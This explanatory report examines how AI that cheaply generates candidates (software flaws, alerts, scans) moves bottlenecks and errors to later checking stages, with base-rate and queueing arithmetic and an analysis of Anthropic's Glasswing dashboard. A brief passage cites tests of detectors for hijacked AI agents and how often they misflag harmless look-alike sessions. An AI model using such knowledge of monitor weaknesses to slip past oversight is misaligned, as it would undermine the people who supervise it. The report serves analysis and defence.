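# Where errors collect when AI removes an analysis bottleneck

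## What changes when AI makes candidates cheap to produce

Many decisions involve narrowing down a large number of possibilities. A hospital reads thousands of breast scans to find the few that show cancer, and a company's security team goes through the day's alerts looking for the one that marks a real break-in. An early stage of this work picks out items that might matter, and later stages check them, decide what to do and do it. In several fields, artificial intelligence (AI) has made the early stage take far less effort, while the later stages still depend largely on skilled people's time. This changes how many errors the process makes and where they occur.

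### Five stages and two kinds of error

A *candidate* is an item that the first stage puts forward as possibly real or worth acting on. The AI company Anthropic uses the word this way in its public count of the software flaws that its Claude models have found. *About this dashboard* (2026), the glossary to that count, defines candidates as all the crashes and suspected flaws that Claude produced, before anyone has sorted them.

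The process has five stages. Finding produces candidates, and checking establishes whether each one is real. Deciding determines what to do about the real ones, since some may be too minor or too risky to act on. Acting carries out the decision. Following up looks at what happened afterwards, including, in a well-run process, to candidates rejected at earlier stages.

| Stage | Medical screening | Security operations | Software flaws | Military targeting |
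|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Software or a radiologist marks a suspicious scan | Monitoring software raises an alert | A model reports a possible flaw | A system proposes a person or building |
| Check | A second reader looks, or the patient has more tests | An analyst investigates | A reviewer tries to reproduce the flaw | An analyst compares the proposal with other intelligence |
| Decide | Doctor and patient choose a treatment, or none | The team declares an incident or closes the alert | The software's maintainer judges whether it endangers users | A commander approves or refuses |
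| Act | Treatment | The team cuts off the affected machine | The maintainer writes and releases a fix | Strike |
| Follow up | Later scans, and a count of cancers that screening missed | A review of how the intruder got in | A check that users have installed the fix | An assessment of the damage and of who was hurt |

The four fields in the table supply most of the evidence. Medical screening looks for disease in people who have no symptoms, and doctors have counted its errors for decades. Security operations teams watch an organisation's computers and sort the alerts. AI-found software flaws are the newest case. During 2026, language models began to report weaknesses in widely used programs faster than their maintainers could assess them. The evidence on target generation in Gaza and Iran comes mostly from journalists, because outsiders can see little of the review.

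Any of the first three stages can go wrong in two ways. *NHS population screening explained*, the British government's guide to its screening programmes, defines a false positive as a person who tests positive but does not have the condition, and a false negative as a person who tests negative but does. A false negative is also called a *miss*. Likewise, a reviewer can confirm a flaw that does not exist or dismiss one that does. A false positive creates work for the next stage, where someone has a fair chance of noticing it. A miss creates no further work, so unless someone rechecks the rejected items, it goes unnoticed until the cancer grows or the intruder does damage.

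The number of each type of error a process makes depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of examined items that truly are what the search is meant to find.

### Why a faster first stage moves the bottleneck

The *bottleneck* is the stage whose capacity limits how much the whole process can finish. A couple looking for a flat to rent might find four promising adverts a week and have time for six viewings. Finding adverts is their bottleneck. Then they install an app that finds sixty a week. They now view six flats a week and leave 54 unviewed, because viewing has become the bottleneck. If friends help and the couple can manage twenty viewings, the next bottleneck may be the landlords, who take a week to answer an application.

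The app helped, but finding fifteen times as many adverts only raised their viewings from four to six. Under Amdahl's law, a related engineering rule about time, speeding up one part of a job saves no more than the time that part used to take. Blekhman applies this to research in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. If reading the literature and coming up with hypotheses take 5% of a project, doing both a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

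Software security went through this shift in the spring of 2026. In May, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that progress had depended on how quickly people could find new flaws, but now depended on how quickly they could verify, disclose and patch them. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team of the programming language Go, came to much the same view from the receiving end. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, he writes that the bottleneck is now working out which reports are real. Checking them takes a lot of labour. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

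The shift is weaker where a machine can also do the checking. Software can test a mathematical proof against formal rules, but a laboratory has to make a newly designed protein before anyone knows whether it works. So the first question about any process is how much of its checking still needs a person, a laboratory or a site visit.

### Four ways errors move downstream

More candidates mean more false ones, even if the finder is as accurate as before. Suppose one advert in ten misdescribes the flat. At four adverts a week the couple meet a bad one every two or three weeks, and at sixty they have six a week to weed out. A more accurate finder lowers that number but doesn't necessarily reduce the work of checking. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes this at curl, the data-transfer tool whose development he leads. Early AI reports often described functions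 and crashes that did not exist. Later ones are mostly competent but take longer to process, because a well-written report that is right about the code but wrong about the danger has to be properly investigated before anyone can reject it.

The base rate also tends to fall when the search widens. People with little capacity look first where they expect to find something, so widening the search mostly adds places with worse odds. In medicine, for example, diagnosis examines people with symptoms, while screening, as AFMC's *Chapter 9 Screening* puts it, examines people at apparently average risk. Suppose a test catches every case and wrongly flags one healthy person in twenty. Among 1,000 people with symptoms, of whom 200 are ill, it flags all 200 and 40 healthy people. Among 1,000 people without symptoms, of whom 5 are ill, it flags all 5 and about 50 healthy people. A positive result from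 the same test is therefore probably right in the first group but probably wrong in the second. The formulas behind these counts work for any stage of analysis.

A reviewer who works forty hours a week can spend two hours on each of twenty candidates, but only twelve minutes on each of two hundred. Stenberg estimates that a curl report takes hours to days to handle, so twelve minutes would only be enough to check whether it looks plausible. Reviewers will then accept some false candidates that look plausible and reject some true ones that don't. The rushed items are still labeled "reviewed", so a manager who counts completed reviews will see a tenfold improvement. How far reviewers' accuracy drops under such loads is a question for experiments, and the answer varies with the task.

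The hardest errors to catch are the ones that every stage inherits. If a landlord's advert gives the wrong floor area, the app filters on that figure, the couple rank flats by it, and a friend who checks the ranking against the advert confirms the mistake. This is a *shared error*, which a later check cannot catch because it relies on the same faulty data or assumption. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* describes a software version. When AI writes a program, AI tools review it and the organisation treats their findings as decisions, there may be no independent account of what the program was meant to do. Volume makes this worse. Ten people searching by hand make different mistakes, so comparing their work exposes some of them, but one model can apply the same wrong assumption to ten thousand items, and comparing those items will not reveal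 it.

### Errors that waiting creates

A process can avoid rushing by giving every candidate its full two hours and letting the rest queue, but the delay causes other errors. After four weeks the couple have 216 unseen adverts, enough for 36 weeks of viewings. Many of those flats will have gone by the time the couple reach them, so their adverts will be *stale*, meaning true when the app found them but false by the time anyone acts on them. In screening, a delay gives a tumour time to grow. In targeting, the people inside a building can change within hours.

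A queue of unchecked candidates also creates duplicates. If a couple hasn't yet visited a flat when a second agent lists it, they may view it twice. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes a May 2026 message in which the head of the Linux kernel project complained that its security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. The project's new guidance adds that such bugs often come from several researchers on the same day, so some duplicates appear without any delay. These are easy to confuse with duplicates caused by waiting. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity argues that the longer findings sit, the more likely somebody else is to fix them first, and takes a jump in duplicates on Anthropic's list as a sign of this. Anthropic's explanation is that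 many of its reports repeated its other findings. If Anthropic is right, better sorting at the start would have helped more than faster checking.

### Two measurements from 2026

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much a gain in writing code shrinks by the time software is released. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each one who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone, all three together, wrote about seventeen times as many lines of code. Commits, the saved sets of changes usually used to measure coding activity, rose by 180%. The number of projects each developer worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the finished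 versions sent to users, rose by 30%.

The 180% and 30% figures are not quite comparable. The 30% excludes agents that work alone, because they cannot issue a release, and the matching rise in commits is about 140%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap, which is still large, to human stages such as reviewing proposed changes and launching the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one cannot easily replace the other and extra code is worth little without extra human work. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* quotes Demirer as saying that some of these bottlenecks are technical tasks that AI does badly.

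Two other explanations are plausible. Each release may now contain more than it used to, which a count of releases would not show. Or much of the new code may not have been worth shipping. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in the big app marketplaces but no rise in total use during the apps' first three months. They cannot tell whether the apps were poor or users were slow to discover them.

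*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about how AI had changed their work. On average they reported saving nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage over the past two years. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it verifying what the AI had produced.

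These are scientists' impressions of their own work, and Hall notes that the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may over-represent heavy users of AI. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team had not examined how good the waiting hypotheses were, though he suspects that many are worth considering. Their quality matters because a backlog of good ideas is a different problem from a backlog of bad ones. Neither study counted errors, so evidence that a backlog causes mistakes has to come from fields where someone later checked the decisions.

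### What the extra volume is good for

Some of the additional candidates are real and would have been missed without AI. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this is more than ten times as many as an earlier model helped Mozilla find in version 148. Mozilla had its own engineers to fix its own product, but many open-source projects depend on volunteers. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

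Cancer screening rests on the same hope, that finding more cases earlier will save lives. It aims to reduce deaths and illness through early treatment, as with breast cancer, or to prevent cancers by treating their precursors, as with cervical cancer (WHO, 2022). But an early finding helps only if the patient then gets a diagnosis and treatment. WHO's *When is screening for cancer the right course of action* (2022) therefore advises governments to make sure they can provide every step, from timely diagnosis to follow-up, before they start or expand a screening programme.

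## Calculating how many errors pass each stage

Each stage passes on some of the items it receives and rejects the rest. You can estimate how many mistakes it will make from three numbers. The *base rate* is the share of incoming items that are true, *sensitivity* is the share of true items that the stage passes on, and the *false positive rate* is the share of untrue items that it passes on. Engineers often call a candidate that a tool puts forward a *flag*.

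### The share of flags that are true

Suppose an AI tool examines 100,000 pieces of code for security flaws. The base rate is 1%, so 1,000 pieces have a flaw and 99,000 are sound. The tool's sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 900 of the flawed pieces and misses 100. Its false positive rate is 5%, so it also flags 4,950 sound pieces. Reviewers receive 5,850 flags, of which 900, or about 15%, are real.

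That 15% is the *positive predictive value*, the share of passed-on items that are true. Security researchers usually call it precision. The tool handles 90% of flawed code and 95% of sound code correctly, but there is 99 times as much sound code, so most of the items it passes on are errors. Many people would guess that the share is near 90% because they forget this difference in size, a mistake known as the *base-rate fallacy*.

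The same calculation works with shares in place of counts. Call the base rate *b*, the sensitivity *s* and the false positive rate *f*. True flags make up *b* × *s* of all the items, and false flags make up (1 − *b*) × *f*. Therefore:

**positive predictive value = (*b* × *s*) ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)**

In the example, *b* × *s* is 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 and (1 − *b*) × *f* is 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. Dividing 0.009 by the sum of the two, 0.0585, gives 0.154.

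When true items are rare, 1 − *b* is close to 1, and the number of true flags for each false one is roughly *b* × *s* ÷ *f*. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth therefore gives ten times as many true flags per false one, while raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% improves the ratio by only a ninth. In *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability*, Gu, Fogla and colleagues reached a similar result using an index, from 0 to 1, of how much an alarm system reduces uncertainty about whether a break-in is happening. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and false positive and miss rates of 10%, cutting false positives tenfold raised the index from 0.14 to 0.31, while cutting misses tenfold raised it only to 0.18.

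A high share of correct rejections is almost no evidence that a tool catches what it should. Of the 94,150 pieces of code that the tool rejected, 100 have a flaw, so 99.9% of the rejections are correct. But if the tool had flagged nothing, it would have rejected every piece, and 99% of those rejections would still have been correct.

### Three kinds of growth

The number of flags can grow because the tool examines more code of the same kind, because it searches code where flaws are rarer, or because someone lowers the score needed to raise a flag.

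If the company owns ten times as much code and the new code is like the old, the tool produces 9,000 true flags and 49,500 false ones. The positive predictive value is still 15%, so the checkers find as many real flaws per hour as before, but they need ten times as many hours. Missed flaws also rise tenfold, to 1,000.

Suppose instead that the tool also searches 900,000 pieces of code that the company's engineers had always skipped as unlikely to matter, and that none of them contain flaws. The full million pieces still contain only 1,000 flaws, so the base rate falls to 0.1%. The tool flags 900 flawed pieces and 49,950 sound ones, and its positive predictive value drops to 1.8%. Its detection and false positive rates haven't changed, but the checkers do almost nine times the work to find the same flaws.

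Real searches usually find some flaws. If the additional code held 90, the tool would find 81 of them and raise about 45,000 false flags. That's about 555 false flags for each extra flaw found, compared with 5.5 in the original search. Checking that many may still be worthwhile to find a flaw that could shut down a hospital.

The calculation also assumes that the tool's false positive rate is the same in the new area, which can be far from true. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested software that checks the record of an AI agent's actions for signs that an attacker has taken it over. One detector wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of *hard negatives*, harmless sessions that resemble attacks. If attackers hijack 2% of sessions, 11.7% of this detector's alerts are real when all the harmless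 sessions are ordinary, but only 3.9% are real when they are all hard negatives. Anyone planning a wider search should first measure the false positive rate on a sample from the new area.

Most detection tools score each item and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more true items but also lets in more false ones. Analysts show this trade-off with a *ROC curve*, short for receiver operating characteristic, a term from wartime radar research. The curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left, where the tool flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything.

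A useful tool gives its highest scores mostly to true items, so its ROC curve climbs steeply while the tool flags only the most suspicious items, then flattens as a lower threshold lets in doubtful ones. The slope at any point is the sensitivity gained per unit increase in false positive rate. Because the slope keeps falling, the flags added by lowering the threshold are less likely to be correct, on average, than those the tool was already producing.

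Suppose the company lowers its threshold so that sensitivity rises from 90% to 95% and the false positive rate from 5% to 15%. On the original 100,000 pieces of code, the tool now finds 950 flaws and raises 14,850 false flags. The positive predictive value across all flags is 6%, but only 50 of the 9,950 added flags, about one in 200, are real flaws. Someone who looks only at the 6% will think the added flags are more worth checking than they are.

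*Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) gives more realistic points on such a curve, modelled on a detector from a 1998 evaluation run for the US defence research agency DARPA. One day of the simulated traffic contained 43 attempted intrusions among 660,000 network sessions. At its strictest setting, the detector catches 60% of intrusions and wrongly flags 2 in 100,000 harmless sessions, or about 26 intrusions and 13 false alarms for that day. At its loosest, it catches 72% and wrongly flags 15 in 100,000, or about 31 intrusions and 99 false alarms, which is five more intrusions and 86 more false alarms than at the strictest setting.

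| Change to the example | Items examined | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 100 |
| More of the same mix | 1,000,000 | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% | 1,000 |
| Wider search, no further flaws | 1,000,000 | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% | 100 |
| Lower threshold | 100,000 | 950 | 14,850 | 6% | 50 |

A manager who sees only the total number of flags cannot tell these cases apart. Recording each flag's source and score helps. If the checkers still confirm the usual share of high-scoring flags from the old code but a falling share of flags overall, the problem is in the new code or the new threshold.

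### Axelsson's calculation for intrusion detection

The best-known use of this arithmetic is for software that detects computer break-ins. Axelsson considered a hypothetical small site in the 2000 journal article *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The site has a few dozen computers and users, and its machines produce about 1,000,000 log records a day. Axelsson assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, an estimate based on an earlier study of real break-in traces. So 20 of the 1,000,000 records come from intrusions, a base rate of 1 in 50,000.

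He then asked what false alarm rate would make the alarms useful. If the detector catches every intrusive record and wrongly flags 1 harmless record in 100,000, it raises 20 true alarms and about 10 false ones, so two alarms in three are real. With a more realistic sensitivity of 70%, it raises 14 true alarms and the same 10 false ones, so 58% are real. If it wrongly flags 1 harmless record in 1,000, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and even with perfect sensitivity only 2% of its alarms are real, which makes it nearly useless.

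Axelsson wanted at least half the alarms to be real, because his site has a single security officer with other duties. Nobody had tested experimentally how many false alarms such an officer would tolerate, so he relied on research into the control rooms of power stations, paper mills and similar plants. That research suggested that operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

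He compared his requirement with published tests and found that the detectors that look for unusual behaviour had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that match known attack patterns came close to the requirement, though he doubted whether their test results would hold in the field.

### Objections to the calculation

Axelsson admitted that his probabilities were subjective and that he had treated all intrusions as one kind, when some are much harder to detect than others. But his conclusion doesn't depend heavily on the exact figures. If there were ten times as many intrusions, more than four out of five alarms from a detector that wrongly flags 1 record in 1,000 would still be false.

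Deciding what to count is harder. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, a critique of the DARPA evaluation, McHugh (2000) argues that a false alarm rate means little until one knows what it is a percentage of. Some detectors judge every packet of network data and others judge a whole session. McHugh thinks the denominator should be the number of decisions the detector made on harmless data. Axelsson's example treats ten log records as one event, so the site has 100,000 events a day, and one false alarm a day is a rate of 1 in 100,000. Dividing by records instead would make the rate 1 in 1,000,000, although the officer would still get one false alarm a day.

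McHugh also objects to reporting false alarms per day, because that number depends on the amount of traffic. This is a good reason not to use it to compare tools, but a manager needs it to plan the checkers' work and can calculate it by multiplying the false alarm rate by the site's own traffic.

Ulvila and Gaffney reject fixed targets for false alarms because such targets leave out the cost of a miss. In their example, the loosest setting catches five more intrusions but raises 86 more false alarms, so it is worth using if a missed intrusion costs more than about 17 times as much as responding to a false alarm. They assume a ratio of 500, which makes the loosest setting clearly the best, even though only about a quarter of its alarms are real. Gu and colleagues rightly reply that such cost figures are often subjective, but any threshold a team picks implies a cost ratio, even if the team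 never states one.

*One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a tool that looks for malicious code in software packages. For PyPI, the public library of Python packages, the researchers set a false positive rate of 0.1%, which produced about 2.5 true and 2.2 false alerts a day. A company that uses far fewer packages could tolerate a setting with a 10% false positive rate on test data. It had 46 false alerts in 37 days and no attacks, so the positive predictive value was zero. But reviewing the alerts took only a few minutes a day, which is little work for a tool that might one day stop an attack.

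### What later studies measured

Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), of the US Army Research Laboratory, repeated the exercise in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*. He took a published traffic figure from 2011, 2.5 terabytes a day, and a false positive rate of 0.37%, which was good for the time. Together they produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst handles 12 an hour, a single tool needs nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. This is an upper extreme because it treats every packet as a separate alarm, and Erbacher grants that analysing whole sessions causes less trouble. The trend he reports is more informative, since even in the best case, false alarm rates had fallen only about tenfold since Axelsson's article, while the volume of data had grown by much more.

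*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, uses counts rather than assumptions. It analyses 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where a security team of nine received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts were related to successful attacks. Another 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were *benign triggers*, where the software correctly detected activity that had a legitimate explanation.

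In these figures, the positive predictive value is 0.01% if only successful attacks count as true items and 27% if failed attempts count as well. A team has to settle this definition before it compares its results with anyone else's.

Alerts also repeat one another. In the same years the centre suffered eleven successful attacks, and 0.01% of 115 million alerts is more than 11,000, or about a thousand for each attack. One database break-in in November 2021 set off 1,069 alerts of a single type. Grouping such alerts would reduce the number to review without losing anything. Since 2020 a system has also handled some alerts automatically, so the centre's nine analysts do not read them all. The study covers only one site, with an unusually open network.

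Researchers often test detectors on data in which attacks are common, which hides how many alerts would be false if attacks were rare. In eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. The detector they use as their main example has an *area under the ROC curve* of 0.879, meaning that it scores a random attack above a random harmless session 88% of the time. On their test data, where half the sessions are attacks, about 80% of its alerts are real. At a 2% attack rate and the same threshold, 7.6% of its alerts are real. The area under the curve is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

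*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found the base-rate fallacy in a tenth of them. Of the authors who answered its survey, 77% agreed that the fallacy was common in the field. Other summary scores can also be high even when many alerts are false. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) reports models that scored 0.97 overall on one data set, although only 43% of the events they flagged were attacks.

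*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers graded 1,088 alerts from Microsoft's AI detection system and found 80% correct. This is consistent with Axelsson, because the formula predicts that a detector does much better when an earlier stage has already raised the base rate. The system looks at incidents already under investigation, where real attacks are much more common than in raw logs. It raised an alert in 15% of those incidents. The 80% figure comes from the vendor and covers only the alerts that customers graded, which may differ from the rest.

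### Adding a second check

Suppose someone checks the code tool's flags and passes 95% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. For now, these rates stay the same however many flags arrive, though real reviewers' accuracy can change with load. In the narrow search, the checker passes 855 of the 900 true flags and 495 of the 4,950 false ones, so 63% of the confirmed flags are real, up from 15% before the check. In the wide search, the checker again passes 855 true flags but also passes 4,995 false ones, so only 15% of the confirmed flags are real.

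| | Narrow search | Wide search |
|---|---|---|
| Flags to check | 5,850 | 50,850 |
| Real flaws confirmed | 855 | 855 |
| False flags confirmed | 495 | 4,995 |
| Share of confirmed flags that are real | 63% | 15% |
| Flaws missed by the tool | 100 | 100 |
| Flaws rejected by the checker | 45 | 45 |

In the wide search, the checker reviews 50,850 flags and passes 5,850, of which about 15% are real. The narrow search produced about as many flags, with almost the same share real, before any checking. Making the search ten times wider without finding anything new therefore cancels the whole benefit of a good check.

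The same formula applies to the second stage, with the first stage's positive predictive value as the base rate (15% in the narrow search and 1.8% in the wide search). If the two stages err independently, their combined sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% and their combined false positive rate is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. Each further check multiplies these figures by its own rates, so it removes many false flags but always loses a few real flaws.

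Ulvila and Gaffney work out the same rule for two independent detectors and compare it with responding when either detector raises an alarm. Suppose a team pairs their better detector, at its loosest setting, with a weaker one that catches 52% of intrusions and wrongly flags 1 harmless session in 1,000. On the day with 43 intrusions, responding only when both agree would catch about 16, and the team could expect a false alarm roughly once in ten days. Responding to either would catch about 37 but produce some 760 false alarms that day. The better policy depends on the base rate and how serious a missed intrusion is. For the conditions of the DARPA test, Ulvila and Gaffney recommend responding to either.

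Waiting can serve as a second check that takes little extra work. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* models a system that waits for further signals about the same user before acting on an alarm. In simulations, a simple version of this policy did better than others often used in practice, such as acting after a set number of alarms. But the further signals come from the same detector, which may make the same mistake each time.

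Assuming that the two checks err independently tends to overstate the second check's accuracy. The tool has already misjudged the false flags that reach a checker, so they are harder than average to recognize. In Abbasi and colleagues' data, look-alikes made up 27% of the harmless sessions but about 55% of the false alerts, as estimated from the detector's error rates. A checker who rejects 90% of ordinary untrue items may reject far fewer of these false flags. The checker's error rates should therefore come from flags the tool actually raised.

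### Errors that both stages share

Some of the false flags may be shared errors, like the wrong floor area in the flat advert. Suppose a program's documentation wrongly states that a function accepts data from strangers. The AI tool flags the function as dangerous, and a checker who reads the same documentation confirms the flag.

If 5% of the false flags in the narrow search are of this kind, about 248 of the 4,950, all of them get through. The checker also passes 10% of the other 4,702, or about 470. In total, about 718 false flags get through, compared with the 495 calculated by assuming independence.

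The difference becomes proportionally much larger if the company trains its checkers to pass only 1% of the false flags they can recognise. If all errors were independent, false passes would fall from 495 to about 50. With the shared errors, they fall from 718 to about 295, because the checkers still pass the 248 false flags they can't recognise.

| Share of recognisable false flags that the checker passes | False passes if all errors are independent | False passes if 5% of false flags are shared errors |
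|---|---|---|
| 10% | 495 | 718 |
| 1% | 50 | 295 |
| 0% | 0 | 248 |

If *c* is the share of false flags that rest on common data and *k* is the checker's pass rate for the rest, the share of all false flags that get through is *c* + (1 − *c*) × *k*. This never drops below *c*, however small *k* becomes. If *c* is 5%, false flags that rest on common data make up about a third of those that get through when *k* is 10%, and 84% when *k* is 1%. As the checker improves, a larger share of the remaining mistakes comes from the common data.

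This affects which kind of check to add. Suppose the checkers already pass only 1% and the company can add one more check. If it hires equally good people who read the same documentation, about 248 false flags still get through. If it hires people who reject only 90% of false flags but find out for themselves how the program behaves, so they catch shared errors at the same rate as other errors, about 29 get through. The weaker check is far more useful because it uses a separate source of information.

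In the wide search, a checker who wrongly accepts 5% of the false flags would pass about 2,500 of them, nearly three times the number of real flaws that survive the check. Even if the checker accepted no other false flags, only about a quarter of the final list would be real flaws.

The 5% here is invented, and few organisations know their own figure. Test flags made from correct documentation would not reveal it, because the checker would score the usual 10% on them. To estimate it, somebody has to recheck a sample of confirmed flags against a source that neither the tool nor the checker used.

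Stages can also share misses. Yang and colleagues found that four of the eleven successful attacks at the supercomputing centre could not have been detected from the network alerts. A second analyst or AI tool working only from those alerts would have missed the same four, and measures of agreement between the two would not have shown the problem.

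## Finding where errors pile up among software flaws found by AI

So far, we have assumed in our calculations that someone checks every flag. When flags arrive faster than people can check them, some wait and others go through with a lighter check or none. To find where errors collect, we therefore need to find the queues first.

### Counting arrivals and completions

A team can count how many items arrive at each stage, and how many the stage finishes, over a period such as a month. Rejected items count as finished because they also take up a checker's time. *Utilisation* is the rate at which work arrives divided by the rate at which the stage can do it. The stage with the highest utilisation is the bottleneck, and if its utilisation is above 100%, its queue keeps growing.

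A stage's output shows its capacity only if work was always waiting. A checker who finished thirty items a day but ran out of work each afternoon might have managed sixty. Stages after the bottleneck often look slow because little work reaches them.

Queues also form below 100%, because items arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. In the simplest model of a queue:

**average time in the system = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)**

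Both rates are per day, and the time covers the wait as well as the check itself. For a team that can check 50 candidates a day, the formula gives these results:

| Arrivals a day | Utilisation | Average time in the system | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 0.04 days | 1 |
| 40 | 80% | 0.1 days | 4 |
| 45 | 90% | 0.2 days | 9 |
| 49 | 98% | 1 day | 49 |
| 60 | 120% | keeps rising | grows by 10 a day |

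The last column is the arrival rate multiplied by the average time. Raising arrivals from 45 to 49 a day adds 9% more work but makes the average time five times as long. A manager who gives a little more work to a team at 90% of capacity may be surprised by the delay.

A backlog also outlasts the surge that caused it. After 30 days at 60 arrivals a day, 300 candidates are waiting. If arrivals then fall back to 45 a day, the team can clear only five of the waiting candidates each day, so it needs another 60 days to catch up.

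The formula assumes that candidates arrive one at a time and at random, and that the team works like a single checker whose time per candidate varies a good deal. An AI scan can deliver a thousand candidates overnight, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts. If several checkers each spend hours on one candidate, those hours add to the delay. The formula is still a good guide to how sharply delay rises as a team approaches its limit.

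### Three queues on Anthropic's dashboard

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, lets about fifty partner organisations search their own software with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also scans more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six outside security firms try to reproduce some of the candidate flaws from these scans, rate how severe the real ones are and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic sends other candidates to maintainers without that review.

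Anthropic (2026) gives running totals for each step on its public dashboard. The table compares the totals for 2 November 2026 with those that Anthropic (2026) gave on 22 May, 164 days earlier. "Reported" here means sent to the maintainers. Anthropic calls these flaws "disclosed", which does not mean made public, as Coopersmith (2026) pointed out to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

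| | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Confirmed valid | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | 9 |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 | 13 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

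These rates are rough because the May totals cover only Mythos Preview, the November totals include other Claude models, and Anthropic removed some duplicates from its totals between May and November.

The first queue is for review by the outside firms. Excluding candidates that skipped this step, about 78 a day needed review and the firms finished 27, which puts utilisation near 290%. By November, some 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed nor reported, up from about 20,000 in May. At their average pace, the firms would need almost three years to review them, even if Claude found nothing more.

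In June, Garrity (2026) estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates. He divided all 23,019 candidates by the pace at which reports had gone out, although not every candidate would deserve a report. The same calculation with the November total and the pace since May gives almost five years.

The second queue holds confirmed flaws that Anthropic has not yet reported. The confirmed and reported totals differed by 1,259 in May and 4,147 in November. Some of these flaws will never need a report because someone else has already reported them. Anthropic attributes the rest to limited capacity, but it also says that it contacts maintainers according to how severe the flaws are and how many reports the maintainers already have. So part of this queue exists because maintainers are short of capacity,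 and adding staff at Anthropic would do little to shorten that part.

The third queue is with the maintainers, who received 21 reports a day and patched three a day. Anthropic calls human triage and review the rate-limiting step. This is true of how many flaws get reported, but these figures suggest that maintainers are the tighter limit on how many get fixed. If the firms doubled their output, most of the additional reports would be left waiting for maintainers to patch the flaws.

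The ratio of 21 to three overstates the maintainers' utilisation, because the dashboard doesn't count the reports that they examined and rejected. The ratio also combines 680 projects, each with its own queue. The average is between seven and eight reports per project, which a funded team could handle but a lone volunteer might not.

The falling acknowledgement rate is another sign of strain. Maintainers had responded to 91% of reports in May but only 71% in November, and the number without a response rose from 145 to 1,452. Some of the unanswered reports were probably recent, so maintainers may not have had time to respond.

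### What "94.2% valid" leaves out

The outside firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, a positive predictive value of 94.2%. The reviewed findings are only 17% of all candidates, and they are not a random sample because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look critical or highly severe. The share of real flaws among the unreviewed candidates could be higher or lower. If it were half, the share for the whole list would be about 57%.

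There is some reason to expect a lower share, since Anthropic's candidates include suspicions that nobody has tried to reproduce. Carefully checking a random sample of a few hundred unreviewed candidates would settle the question with modest effort.

The "valid" count also includes real bugs that someone had already reported and "won't fix" findings, where the bug exists but the maintainer is unlikely to act, perhaps because attackers cannot normally reach the code. The firms make this judgement before the maintainers have seen the report, and Anthropic accepts that a firm may sometimes get it wrong. It describes the valid count as only one proxy for impact and the number of patches as a more reliable one, though patches are slow to appear.

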